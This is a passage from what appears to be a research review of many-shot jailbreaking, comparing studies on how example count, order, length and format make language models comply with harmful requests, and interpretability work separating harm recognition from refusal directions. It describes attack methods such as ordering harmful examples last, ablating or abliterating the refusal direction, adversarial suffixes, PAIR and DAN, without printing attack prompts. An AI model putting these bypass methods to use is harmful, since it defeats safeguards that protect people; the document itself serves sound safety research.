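In most of the other categories, leaving out examples from the target's own category made the attack less effective, though success still rose as the researchers added examples. In the Anthropic team's separate test on HarmBench, examples from the target's category helped, mostly when there were few of them, but the attack also worked without them. Topic similarity seems to explain only part of the effect.

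Kim and colleagues found that examples on mixed topics had no consistent advantage over examples on a single topic. They suggest this is because they took most of their examples from public datasets, whereas Anthropic had a model write new ones. Examples that are new to a model might teach it more, but neither team tested this directly.

Dai and Patel conclude that the relevant signal is the harmfulness of the request in each example. Their controls make this plausible, but a model could also be distinguishing the examples by whether it would normally refuse the requests. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so an example of compliance with one conflicts with the model's prediction of how an assistant would respond, whereas compliance with a harmless request doesn't. The model could respond to this conflict using only its signal for refusal. To separate the two explanations,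 researchers would need examples with requests that the model recognizes as harmful but normally answers, and examples with requests that it recognizes as harmless but normally refuses.

A model might recognize the first few examples as harmful, learn from them that such requests are acceptable, and no longer class the target request as harmful by the end of the prompt. Its compliance would still depend on the harmful examples alone, as in OLMo. So these experiments are better evidence that a model can tell the examples apart than that it recognizes harm in the request it finally answers.

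### The order of the examples

Dai and Patel also reordered the examples in 64-example prompts, half of which were harmful examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the target request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

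With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 51% of requests when the harmful examples came last, but only 22% to 32% in the other orders. With no examples, it complied with 22%. The effect of the harmful examples therefore fades, or the later harmless ones undo it.

With this mix of 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied with only 16% to 20% of requests when the harmful examples came first, alternated with the harmless ones or appeared in random positions. It complied with 34% when given no examples, so in these orders the mix made it refuse more often, presumably because of the harmless examples.

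This result shows that whatever the harmful examples change can be reversed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they erase a model's recognition of harm for the rest of the conversation. But the experiment can't show whether the harmless conversations restored refusal or only put distance between the harmful examples and the target. Replacing those conversations with plain prose of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

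### Copying the format while still refusing

Many-shot examples also teach a model how an answer should look. To measure this separately from compliance, Dai and Patel added the same opening to every example answer, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!". They checked how often the models copied the opening, including in refusals.

With 64 examples, half of them harmful, 87% of Llama's refusals began with "Answer:". Even the cheerful opening appeared in 52% of its refusals, so Llama often offered to help and then declined. When only a quarter of the examples were harmful, Llama copied their format without becoming more willing to comply. It still used "Answer:" about nine times in ten, but in the matching prompts without added openings, it complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples.

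Gemma, by contrast, used the cheerful opening in 52% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel interpret this as refusal overriding everything else the model has learned from the prompt. A simpler possibility is that Gemma refuses in stock phrases from its training, which replace the copied opening. OLMo fell between the two models, with the cheerful opening in about 15% to 18% of its refusals.

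The cheerful opening also changed the compliance rate, raising it by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Some of the rise could be an error by the judge, WildGuard, which may sometimes have mistaken a friendly opening for compliance. That error can't explain the fall in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious, or disrupted the way it normally writes compliant answers.

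Llama's copying supports the earlier concern that negative log-likelihood can fall just because a model is learning the style of the answers. Kim and colleagues found that as they added examples, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

### Length against content

Kim and colleagues found that context length mattered most and that even random text could weaken safety behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of what Dai and Patel concluded.

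The study's best evidence that the number of examples is not decisive comes from prompts of equal length. These filled a context of about 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B usually complied at that length, and the attack succeeded against them between 64% and 92% of the time in all three versions. The prompts with 2,048 examples worked slightly worse than those with 128.

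Essays and meaningless Latin-like filler also raised compliance in several models. Neither kind of text shows an assistant answering anything, so the models can't have learned to comply from it.

But length alone doesn't explain the results. Compliance often rose early, fell as the prompt grew and, in some models, rose again near the limit. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B harmless dialogues, most of the increase in compliance came with the first one, when the prompt was only a few hundred tokens long. These prompts began with the "Secret Role" instruction, which was itself a jailbreak. A more likely explanation for the early rise is that a brief example of an assistant answering made the model more willing to follow that instruction.

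When the instruction was harmless, harmful examples had little effect until the prompt was more than half full. At full length, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 78% on Llama-3.1-70B, but 22% or less on the other four models compared, two of which never complied. This suggests that some models are vulnerable near the context limit, rather than that safety training generally weakens as prompts get longer.

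The two studies conflict most directly on Llama-3.1-8B, which both tested. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples raised its compliance and harmless ones lowered it, while Kim and colleagues found that harmless dialogues generally worked better than harmful ones. Both results show an effect of content, because harmful and harmless examples would have worked equally well if only length mattered.

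The reversal may have occurred because Meta trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. The model might then identify a long run of harmful dialogues as an attack, but not a run of harmless ones. Kim and colleagues' results fit this idea. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones.

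That doesn't explain why harmful examples worked on the same tuned model in Dai and Patel's study, but differences in method might. Dai and Patel used no jailbreak instruction and presented their examples as real turns in a conversation, while Kim and colleagues wrote theirs out with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. Kim and colleagues also kept only 50 requests, after removing any that the models they screened would answer without examples, whereas Dai and Patel's 1,404 included many that Llama answered without them. Borderline requests are probably easier to push from refusal to compliance, so a modest effect could show up in the larger set but not in the smaller one.

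Scoring may also have contributed. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each answer accepted or rejected the request. The "Secret Role" instruction required the model to open every answer by announcing that it was unrestricted, and GPT-4o could have counted that announcement as a success even if nothing harmful followed.

Dai and Patel's longest prompts held at most 256,000 characters of examples, or roughly 64,000 tokens, about half the length at which Kim and colleagues saw the sharpest rises. Over that shorter range, and without a jailbreak instruction, the evidence that content matters is much stronger than the evidence that length does. The question is still open near 128,000 tokens, because Kim and colleagues tested harmless and meaningless text only with the "Secret Role" instruction. Repeating those tests with an ordinary instruction would show whether length alone can weaken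 refusal.

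## Theories of in-context learning and what they predict

Three theories of in-context learning could explain many-shot jailbreaking. The first is that the model uses the examples as evidence about who is speaking. The second is that reading the examples works like a short round of training. The third attributes the effect to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier text to later text. Researchers developed all three mainly on harmless tasks, so their implications for harm recognition are not obvious.

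### Examples as evidence about the assistant

A model trained on many kinds of writing predicts the next word better if it can tell which kind it is reading. According to Dai and Patel's summary, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. In many-shot jailbreaking, that concept could be the kind of assistant that wrote the replies.

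Suppose there are only two candidates, an ordinary assistant that refuses harmful requests and a compliant one that answers them. If each example is independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the compliant assistant after $n$ shots:

$$O(n) = O(0) \times L^n$$

$O(0)$ is the prior odds that the assistant is compliant, before any examples. $L$ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely an example is if the assistant is compliant than if it is not.

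This example uses invented values of one to a million for the prior odds and 4 for $L$. It also assumes that the chance of a harmful answer equals the probability the model assigns to the hypothesis that it is continuing the compliant assistant.

| Shots | Odds for the compliant assistant | Chance of a harmful answer | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 5 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
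| 10 | about even | 51% | 0.67 |
| 15 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.0009 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0000009 |

Most of the change happens within a few shots, with the chance rising from 6% at 8 shots to 94% at 12. Going from 5 shots to 10 divides the negative log-likelihood by about 10, and going from 10 to 20 divides it by about 700,000, whereas a power law with no floor would divide it by the same number at every doubling. On a log-log plot, the Bayesian curve keeps getting steeper, while the curves Anil and colleagues measured became straight.

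The same paper cites a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of. In the worked case, each shot multiplies the odds by 4, so enough shots will overcome any prior above zero. But if later shots added so little evidence that the total levelled off, no number of shots would overcome a low enough prior.

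### What the Bayesian account implies about harm

In this version of the theory, the chance of complying with the target request $q^*$ after the dialogues $D$ is

$$P(\text{comply} \mid q^*, D) = \sum_c P(\text{comply} \mid q^*, c)\,P(c \mid D)$$

where $c$ is the type of assistant. The dialogues change only the last factor, the belief about which assistant is speaking. The model's view of the request enters through the other factor, which stays the same. So a model could become nearly certain to comply while judging the request exactly as it did before.

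The update depends on something like harm recognition. An example favours the compliant assistant only because the ordinary one would probably have refused. If the model stopped predicting that refusal halfway through the prompt, $L$ would fall to about 1, and further examples would no longer favour the compliant assistant. However, the model may only need to predict refusal, not judge harm.

This also explains why harmless examples made no detectable difference in OLMo, one of the models that Dai and Patel tested. Both kinds of assistant would answer a cooking question, so that example isn't evidence for either. Harmless examples lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma, and explaining that requires the further assumption that ordinary conversations are more likely with an ordinary assistant. This assumption is plausible, but one could make a similar adjustment after seeing almost any result.

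The more serious problem is that Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the model is uncertain about. Instead of two assistants, the model could be choosing between two settings, one in which requests like these are acceptable and one in which they are not. The arithmetic and the compliance curve would be the same, but the examples would change the model's judgment of harm. The Bayesian theory therefore predicts intact harm recognition only if the model is inferring something about the assistant.

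### Fitting the Bayesian account to real curves

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from the same independent evidence and then weaken it to match the power law. They multiply the total evidence from $N$ examples by a discount, $N^{-\alpha}$, so that the log odds become

$$\log O(N) = b + \gamma N \times N^{-\alpha} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

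Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The assistant in the worked case would then reach even odds after about 100 shots instead of 10.

The researchers assume that the negative log-likelihood of successive examples falls as a power law, add up the values, and compare the total with that of an ideal Bayesian learner. They take the discount, meaning the slow growth of evidence, from the data rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule, so the theory doesn't explain it. One natural explanation is that the examples aren't independent. If one model wrote them all in the same style, the hundredth adds little evidence beyond the first ninety-nine.

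The discounted formula also doesn't produce a true power law. Once the compliant assistant is more likely, the negative log-likelihood falls roughly as $e^{-\gamma N^{1-\alpha}}$, which is eventually faster than any power of $N$. The formula produces a slower S-shaped curve that happens to fit well over the range people have tested.

The theory fits the data well. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples from five sets of yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They also steered the model by adding a fixed direction associated with the trait to its activations. The theory treats steering as a change in the prior, so steering should add a constant to the log odds however many examples there are. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The predicted number of examples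 at which the trait took over had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured number. Results were similar for two other small models, and the main fit also held for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

These numbers are impressive for a formula with four constants, although the held-out data differed from the fitted data only in steering strength. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers toward chance. More importantly for this report, the questions were about whether the model would say certain things about itself, so the experiment included no harmful request for it to recognize. The results support the idea that the model has a belief about the persona, but they don't show what happens to its beliefs about harm.

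*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) keeps the assumption that each example is independent evidence, but adds a constant for how efficiently a model learns from each one. Some such correction is needed because a literal calculation makes the attack far too easy. If an ordinary assistant complied once in a thousand times, a compliant assistant would be about a thousand times more likely to produce each example, and two examples would cancel odds of a million to one against the compliant assistant. An efficiency of 0.2 reduces the ratio for each example from 1,000 to about 4.

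They compared their law with two power laws and a logistic curve on seven instruction-tuned models, using reasoning tasks, personality questions and many-shot jailbreaks built from HarmBench. Average errors were nearly identical, at 16% to 17% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve in the worked case looked nothing like a power law, but the biggest disagreements between the laws hardly affect these averages because the researchers measured error on raw probabilities, where 99.9% and 99.9999% are almost the same.

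Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law did better in a toy setting. They trained small models on artificial text from five known sources and fitted each law to the first 5% of the learning curve. The Bayesian law predicted the rest of the curve best, and its estimated priors roughly matched the equal mix of sources in the training text. The researchers don't claim that language models are Bayesian learners, because other laws fit real models equally well and the shape of the curve therefore can't show which law is right.

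They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the estimated prior for unsafe behaviour, but the belief still approached certainty as examples accumulated. In the worked example, if the prior were a thousand times lower, the attack would need only about five more shots.

### Examples as a temporary round of fine-tuning

A different theory compares the prompt to training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that reading $N$ harmful examples changes a model as fine-tuning on them would, but only while it processes that prompt. Real fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ like this:

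$$\theta_{\text{harm}} = \theta_0 - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in example $i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$ points in the direction that increases $\mathcal{L}_i$ fastest, so a step of size $\lambda$ in the opposite direction makes the harmful answer more likely.

The argument rests on two equations, one for weights and one for activations. The weight equation, which Chen and colleagues take from Dherin and colleagues (2025), concerns the layer that follows attention and multiplies its output by a matrix $W$. They apply it one token at a time. Applied to the whole context at once, it becomes

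$$W' = W + \frac{(W\,\Delta A)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

$A(x)$ is the output of attention for the target request alone, and $\Delta A$ is how much the context changes that output. Multiplying both sides by $A(x)$ gives $W'A(x) = W(A(x) + \Delta A)$, so the changed weights produce the same result without the context as the original weights do with it.

For example, suppose we use single numbers in place of matrices, with $W = 2$, and the context raises the attention output from 3 to 5. The layer's result is $2 \times 5 = 10$. Without the context, changing the weight to $10/3$ gives the same result, $10/3 \times 3 = 10$.

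The algebra is correct, but it holds for any text, so a cookbook, a list of refusals or a page of nonsense also "updates the weights" in this sense. The equation contains no loss and no gradient, so it doesn't imply a shift toward harmful answers in particular. Any change in weights can be described as a gradient step on some loss, but the theory requires that loss to be the loss on the harmful examples, and the equation doesn't show that it is.

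The new weights also depend on the request, unlike fine-tuned weights, which stay the same for all later requests. If a second request had an attention output of 4 without the context and 5 with it, the equivalent weight would be 2.5 instead of 3.33.

The activation equation does contain the gradients. Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the model's activation for the target request and $Z^*(x)$ the activation when the harmful examples come before it. Write $\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$ for the average gradient over the examples. Then

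$$Z^*(x) = Z(x;\ \theta - \eta\,\bar g) \approx Z(x;\theta) - \eta\,J(x)\,\bar g$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $J(x)$ measures how the activation responds to small changes in the weights. But the paper introduces the first equality as a definition. It sets the activation after reading the examples equal to the activation after a fine-tuning step, which is the very thing it needs to prove. The rest is an ordinary first-order approximation of what a small training step does. It works when $\eta$ is small enough to ignore the remaining terms, and there's no particular reason to think that an attack that turns refusal into compliance amounts to a small step.

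The factor $1/N$ is also a problem. If every example has a similar gradient $g$, the sum is about $Ng$, and dividing by $N$ leaves $g$, so the shift is the same for 100 examples as for one. The fine-tuning equation does not divide by $N$, so the change it describes does grow with $N$. To explain why more examples make the attack stronger, $\eta$ would have to increase with $N$, and the paper gives no rule for this. A larger $\eta$ would also make the approximation worse just when the attack begins to work. If the gradients differed a lot between examples, averaging would cancel some of the noise and make the direction more reliable, but the shift would still level off.

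Chen and colleagues state the claim more strongly in some places than in others. They call the updates "equivalent to optimizing" on the harmful examples in the abstract, and call the two states "structurally isomorphic" at the end of the theory section. In the introduction and conclusion, they make the more defensible claim that fine-tuning is an interpretation under a first-order approximation. They also observed that the activation for a fixed request drifted steadily as they added examples. This fits the interpretation, but it would also fit most theories in which examples have a cumulative effect. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on the same examples and compare the resulting shift with the one produced by prompting, but they report no such comparison in the main text.

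Even if in-context learning were exactly equivalent to fine-tuning, we still couldn't infer from that alone whether many-shot jailbreaking changes harm recognition. Fine-tuning on harmful answers trains a model to produce them, and the model can reach the same loss either by no longer judging the request harmful or by still judging it harmful but no longer refusing. We would need evidence about fine-tuning itself to know which happens, and the existing evidence is that harmful fine-tuning leaves harm recognition mostly intact.

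### Examples as a pattern to copy

A more mechanical explanation involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If the text contains "A B" and then "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues use a generalized version of this head to show how a power law could arise.

Their toy model first gathers the information from each shot at the shot's last token. A single attention head then gives equal attention to all of these tokens and averages what it finds:

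$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the information from shot $i$. The remaining layers combine this average with the final question and produce an answer. In a prompt such as "banana→yellow, grass→green, sky→", the average would represent something like "give the colour".

With few shots, the average is noisy. Its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the expected chance of a successful attack approaches its limit at the same rate:

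$$P_n \approx P_\infty + \frac{B}{n}$$

where $B$ is a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of $-1$.

The toy model can produce the same exponent in a second way. Attention heads also give some attention to the token that marks the start of the text, and that token's influence fades as shots are added. If it gets ten times as much attention as a single shot, it takes half the total at 10 shots, a tenth at 90 and a hundredth at 990.

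So copying can produce a power law, but not clearly the one observed. The toy model's exponent is always $-1$, while the measured slopes varied, and in the Claude 2.0 family they were steeper for larger models. Claude 2.0's negative log-likelihoods on the malicious-use questions ranged from 400 to 560. Even if they fell across that whole range between 1 and 64 shots, the exponent would be only about $-0.08$, assuming the curve had no floor. A high floor could hide a steeper exponent, so this doesn't refute the toy model, but it gives it little support.

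Copying words can't fully explain the attack, because the target request is new and its answer appears nowhere in the prompt. The heads would have to carry over something more abstract, such as "answer the question", and the rest of the model would have to supply the content. Llama also tends to copy a cheerful opening and then refuse, which is further evidence against word copying alone.

Halawi and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of copying inside real models. According to Dai and Patel, the study found that the influence of false or harmful demonstrations appears late in the model's processing, together with "false induction heads" that copy misleading context. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, so a late effect appears after the earlier layers have done most of their processing.

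Applied to many-shot jailbreaking, this finding would suggest that the model still recognises harm. Early and middle layers could register that the target request is harmful, and heads in the late layers could then override the refusal by copying the compliance in the examples. But agreeing to a dangerous request is more complicated to copy than a wrong answer, so the finding may not transfer. Anil and colleagues' toy model doesn't help settle this, because it places its attention head in a middle layer and doesn't specify what information the head carries, which could include "requests like this are fine".

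### Observations that would separate the theories

| Theory | If the same examples change order | A direct test | Harm recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference about the assistant | No effect, if the examples are independent evidence | Let a different character give the harmful replies; the attack should weaken | Intact |
| Bayesian inference about what is acceptable | No effect, on the same condition | Let a different character give the harmful replies; the attack should still work | Weakened |
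| Implicit fine-tuning | No effect in the averaged formula; some effect if updates happen one after another | Fine-tune on the same examples; the activations should shift in the same way | Undetermined |
| Copying by late attention heads | Depends on where the heads direct their attention | Switch off the heads; compliance should fall | Intact, at least before the late layers |

Most of the models that Dai and Patel tested complied more when the harmful examples came last. The simplest versions of the theories can't explain this, because order makes no difference to independent evidence, an average of gradients, or a head that attends equally to every shot. Chen and colleagues' defence, which adds one example of a refusal, worked far better after the target request than before the harmful dialogues, although their formula adds the two effects regardless of order. All the theories can be adjusted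 to give recent examples more weight, but then the effect of order no longer favours one theory over another. Copying probably needs the least adjustment, because attention heads can easily give more weight to nearby text.

Steering experiments don't distinguish these theories well. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of examples and steering add together on the log-odds scale, as their theory predicts. But if fine-tuning from context shifts activations in a straight line, a steering vector would add to that shift too. Finding that the two effects don't add when the request is harmful would be more informative, but none of these studies tested for this.

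The theories may be compatible. Bayesian inference describes what a model computes, and attention heads and implicit updates are possible ways of computing it. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model carries out its updates. A head that averages over examples could crudely gather evidence about the assistant, in which case the Bayesian and copying accounts would both be right.

The most useful experiment on harm recognition would switch off the attention heads that respond to the examples while measuring the model's harm signal for the target request. If refusal returned and the harm signal stayed high throughout, the examples would have been acting on refusal. If the harm signal was low during the attack and recovered along with refusal, the examples would have been acting on the model's recognition of harm, whichever theory best fits the curve. This experiment requires separate measures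 of harm recognition and refusal.

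## How harm recognition and refusal are measured separately inside a model

Researchers look for harm recognition and refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token and updates in every layer. Attention lets the activation at one token reflect everything before it, so researchers can take a single token near the end of a prompt and check whether its activation differs between harmful and harmless requests.

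The two most important tokens here are the last instruction token and the last prompt token. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text. The chat template then adds a few tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's. The last prompt token is the final one of these, and the model begins its answer directly after it.

### Finding a direction

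The usual method, a difference of means, is the one that Anil and colleagues applied to the speaker tags. Here researchers subtract the average activation for a set of harmless prompts, $D_-$, from the average for a set of harmful ones, $D_+$, with each activation $h(x)$ taken at the same token position and layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

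Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction $v$ would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. A new prompt with the activation (4, 7) would look harmful, since its first number is closer to 5 than to 1.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers often measure how well an activation lines up with a direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or remove the direction, which is called ablation:

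$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. In the example, ablation turns (4, 7) into (0, 7). A reading shows only that a direction is correlated with a behaviour, while steering and ablation test whether the behaviour depends on it.

### The refusal direction and its confusion with harm

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction at every layer and every closing token of the template. For each model, they kept the candidate that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, with little change in other behaviour.

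Without this direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying this could be dangerous.

The yoga answer shows how easily one could mistake the refusal direction for a harm signal. Gemma gave danger as its reason, as we would expect if the direction had made yoga seem harmful. The same answer could also appear if the direction only triggered refusal, because a model steered into refusing still has to write some explanation, and the refusals it learned from probably often mention harm.

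The extraction method has the same ambiguity, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. The difference between the averages could therefore reflect harm, refusal or both. Choosing the candidate by its effect on refusal doesn't settle this, because a true harm signal would also control refusal if the model refuses whatever it judges harmful. Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" as a functional name and warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

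Some later work uses the refusal direction to measure harm. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, projects a model's activations onto this direction and calls the result a "harmfulness score". An attack that disabled only refusal would lower this score, so the model would wrongly appear to have stopped recognizing harm.

Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix, an optimized string of nonsense, to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. The model's activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to refusal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. If the refusal direction measured harm, the drop would mean that the model now represented the requests as harmless. But Arditi and colleagues note that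 Zou and colleagues (2023), who measured a representation of harmfulness, found that adversarial suffixes didn't change it much.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm recognition from refusal in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They first removed the template's closing tokens and measured how often the models refused harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal with closing tokens | Refusal without them |
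|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

This suggests that part of the refusal signal forms only when the model reads the closing tokens. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a prompt without them also has a format that the safety training didn't cover. But it was a good reason to compare the activations before and after those tokens.

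For that comparison, the researchers needed prompts that separated harm from refusal, so they collected harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless requests that the models refused. The harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, such as one about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

They then built two reference clusters from ordinary cases, one of refused harmful requests and one of accepted harmless requests. The centre $\mu^l$ of each cluster is its average activation at layer $l$. The cluster score of a new prompt with activation $h^l$ is

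$$s^l(h^l) = \cos\!\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful cluster. For instance, cosine similarities of 0.8 to that cluster and 0.6 to the other give a score of 0.2.

If a token encodes harm, harmful requests that the model accepts should have positive scores and harmless requests that it refuses should have negative scores. If the token encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed. At the last instruction token, the average scores matched the harm pattern in all three models. At the last prompt token, they matched the refusal pattern, from the early layers on in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Tests of neighbouring tokens showed that only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of prompt by harm in every model.

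The refused harmless requests are the more informative half of this result. At the last instruction token, the score did not group them with the harmful requests, which it would have done if it only picked up alarming words.

These results are averages, but Zhao and colleagues also scored individual prompts on Llama-2 by averaging the cluster score over all layers. The harm score was positive for many, but not all, of the harmful requests the model accepted, so in some cases the model may have complied because it didn't recognize the harm.

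### Steering toward opposite answers

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token, then added each to harmless requests to test whether it caused refusals. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2, yet either one could make a model refuse. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

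Both directions can cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to different answers. They presented a request to the model as something a user wants to do, then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

| Request | Usual answer | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
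| Harmless | "No" | Toward harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Toward refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction makes a model decline an ordinary request and also answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't simply push the model toward negative or agreeable words.

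The results for the refusal direction are weaker. Steering toward refusal itself makes "No" more likely, so the model might answer "No" even if the steering had also made the request seem harmful. The comparison would also have been fairer if the researchers had applied both directions to the same tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 when limited to the instruction.

 

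The steering results cover Qwen2 and Llama-3 but not Llama-2. The wording of the question also varied between models, because the models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question.

Models don't seem to represent harm as a single direction. Zhao and colleagues extracted separate directions for different risk categories. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Steering requests in this category away from their own harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict to "No" every time. Using the political campaigning direction instead did so only 32% of the time, and using an average of the directions for all categories did so 52% of the time. A general harmfulness direction can therefore miss part of what a model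 represents about a particular request.

### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, adversarial suffixes and templates that wrap the request in a scenario generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasion, which rewrites a request to make it sound reasonable, sometimes pushed the harm score below zero as well. Latent Guard, the monitor built on the harm score, classed only 42% to 75% of the successful persuasion prompts as harmful, depending on the model.

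The study did not test many-shot prompts, and these differences make it unsafe to guess the result for them. Persuasion also rewords the request, so a lower harm score may partly reflect a request that looks milder. A many-shot prompt leaves the target request unchanged, so a fall in that request's harm score would have to come from the surrounding dialogues.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score for those requests hardly changed.

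All these readings come from the prompt. *HARC* extends the measurement to the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It averages the activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers and subtracts the average for benign answers to get a harmfulness direction for text the model is writing. It finds a refusal direction for answers similarly, by comparing refusals with harmful answers.

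Harm signals that were low during the prompt could return during the answer. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, pushed Llama's harm signal below zero in the prompt, but it was strong again while the model was writing its answer. The signal returned only partly under CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. *HARC* concludes that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it, too late to change its response.

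That conclusion may be too strong. The answer direction comes from comparing harmful text with benign text on other subjects, so it could reflect dangerous subject matter rather than a judgment that the answer is wrong. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where the signal peaked, which makes a return of the signal easier to find.

Refusal readings also need care, because a high reading on a refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. Under PAIR and the role-play attack DAN, the refusal signal was strong during the answer even while the model was complying. Under PAIR, Llama's refusal signal was already active in the prompt.

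### Asking the model for a verdict

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a request is harmful. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) did this in *Behind Harmful Compliance* with versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that they had jailbroken by changing the weights. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and "abliteration", which edits the refusal direction out of the weights.

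The researchers gave each model a harmful request and asked it to rate how far the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The model answered with a single letter that stood for a number, such as A for 1 and J for 10. The researchers took the rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters, so the result didn't depend on how the model phrased its reply.

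All three methods made the models almost fully compliant, but they affected the models' stated judgments of the requests differently. After reinforcement learning, the models rated the requests about as severely as the original models did, yet complied with the same requests when asked directly. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings fell sharply. Abliteration left the ratings nearly unchanged in Llama and lowered them somewhat in Qwen.

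The collapse after supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with the stable harm score that Zhao and colleagues found. Both could be right if the internal signal survived but the model could no longer report it. Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuning also cut Llama's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 76.9% to 2.4%. A model with such general damage may fail an audit question for reasons that have little to do with harm.

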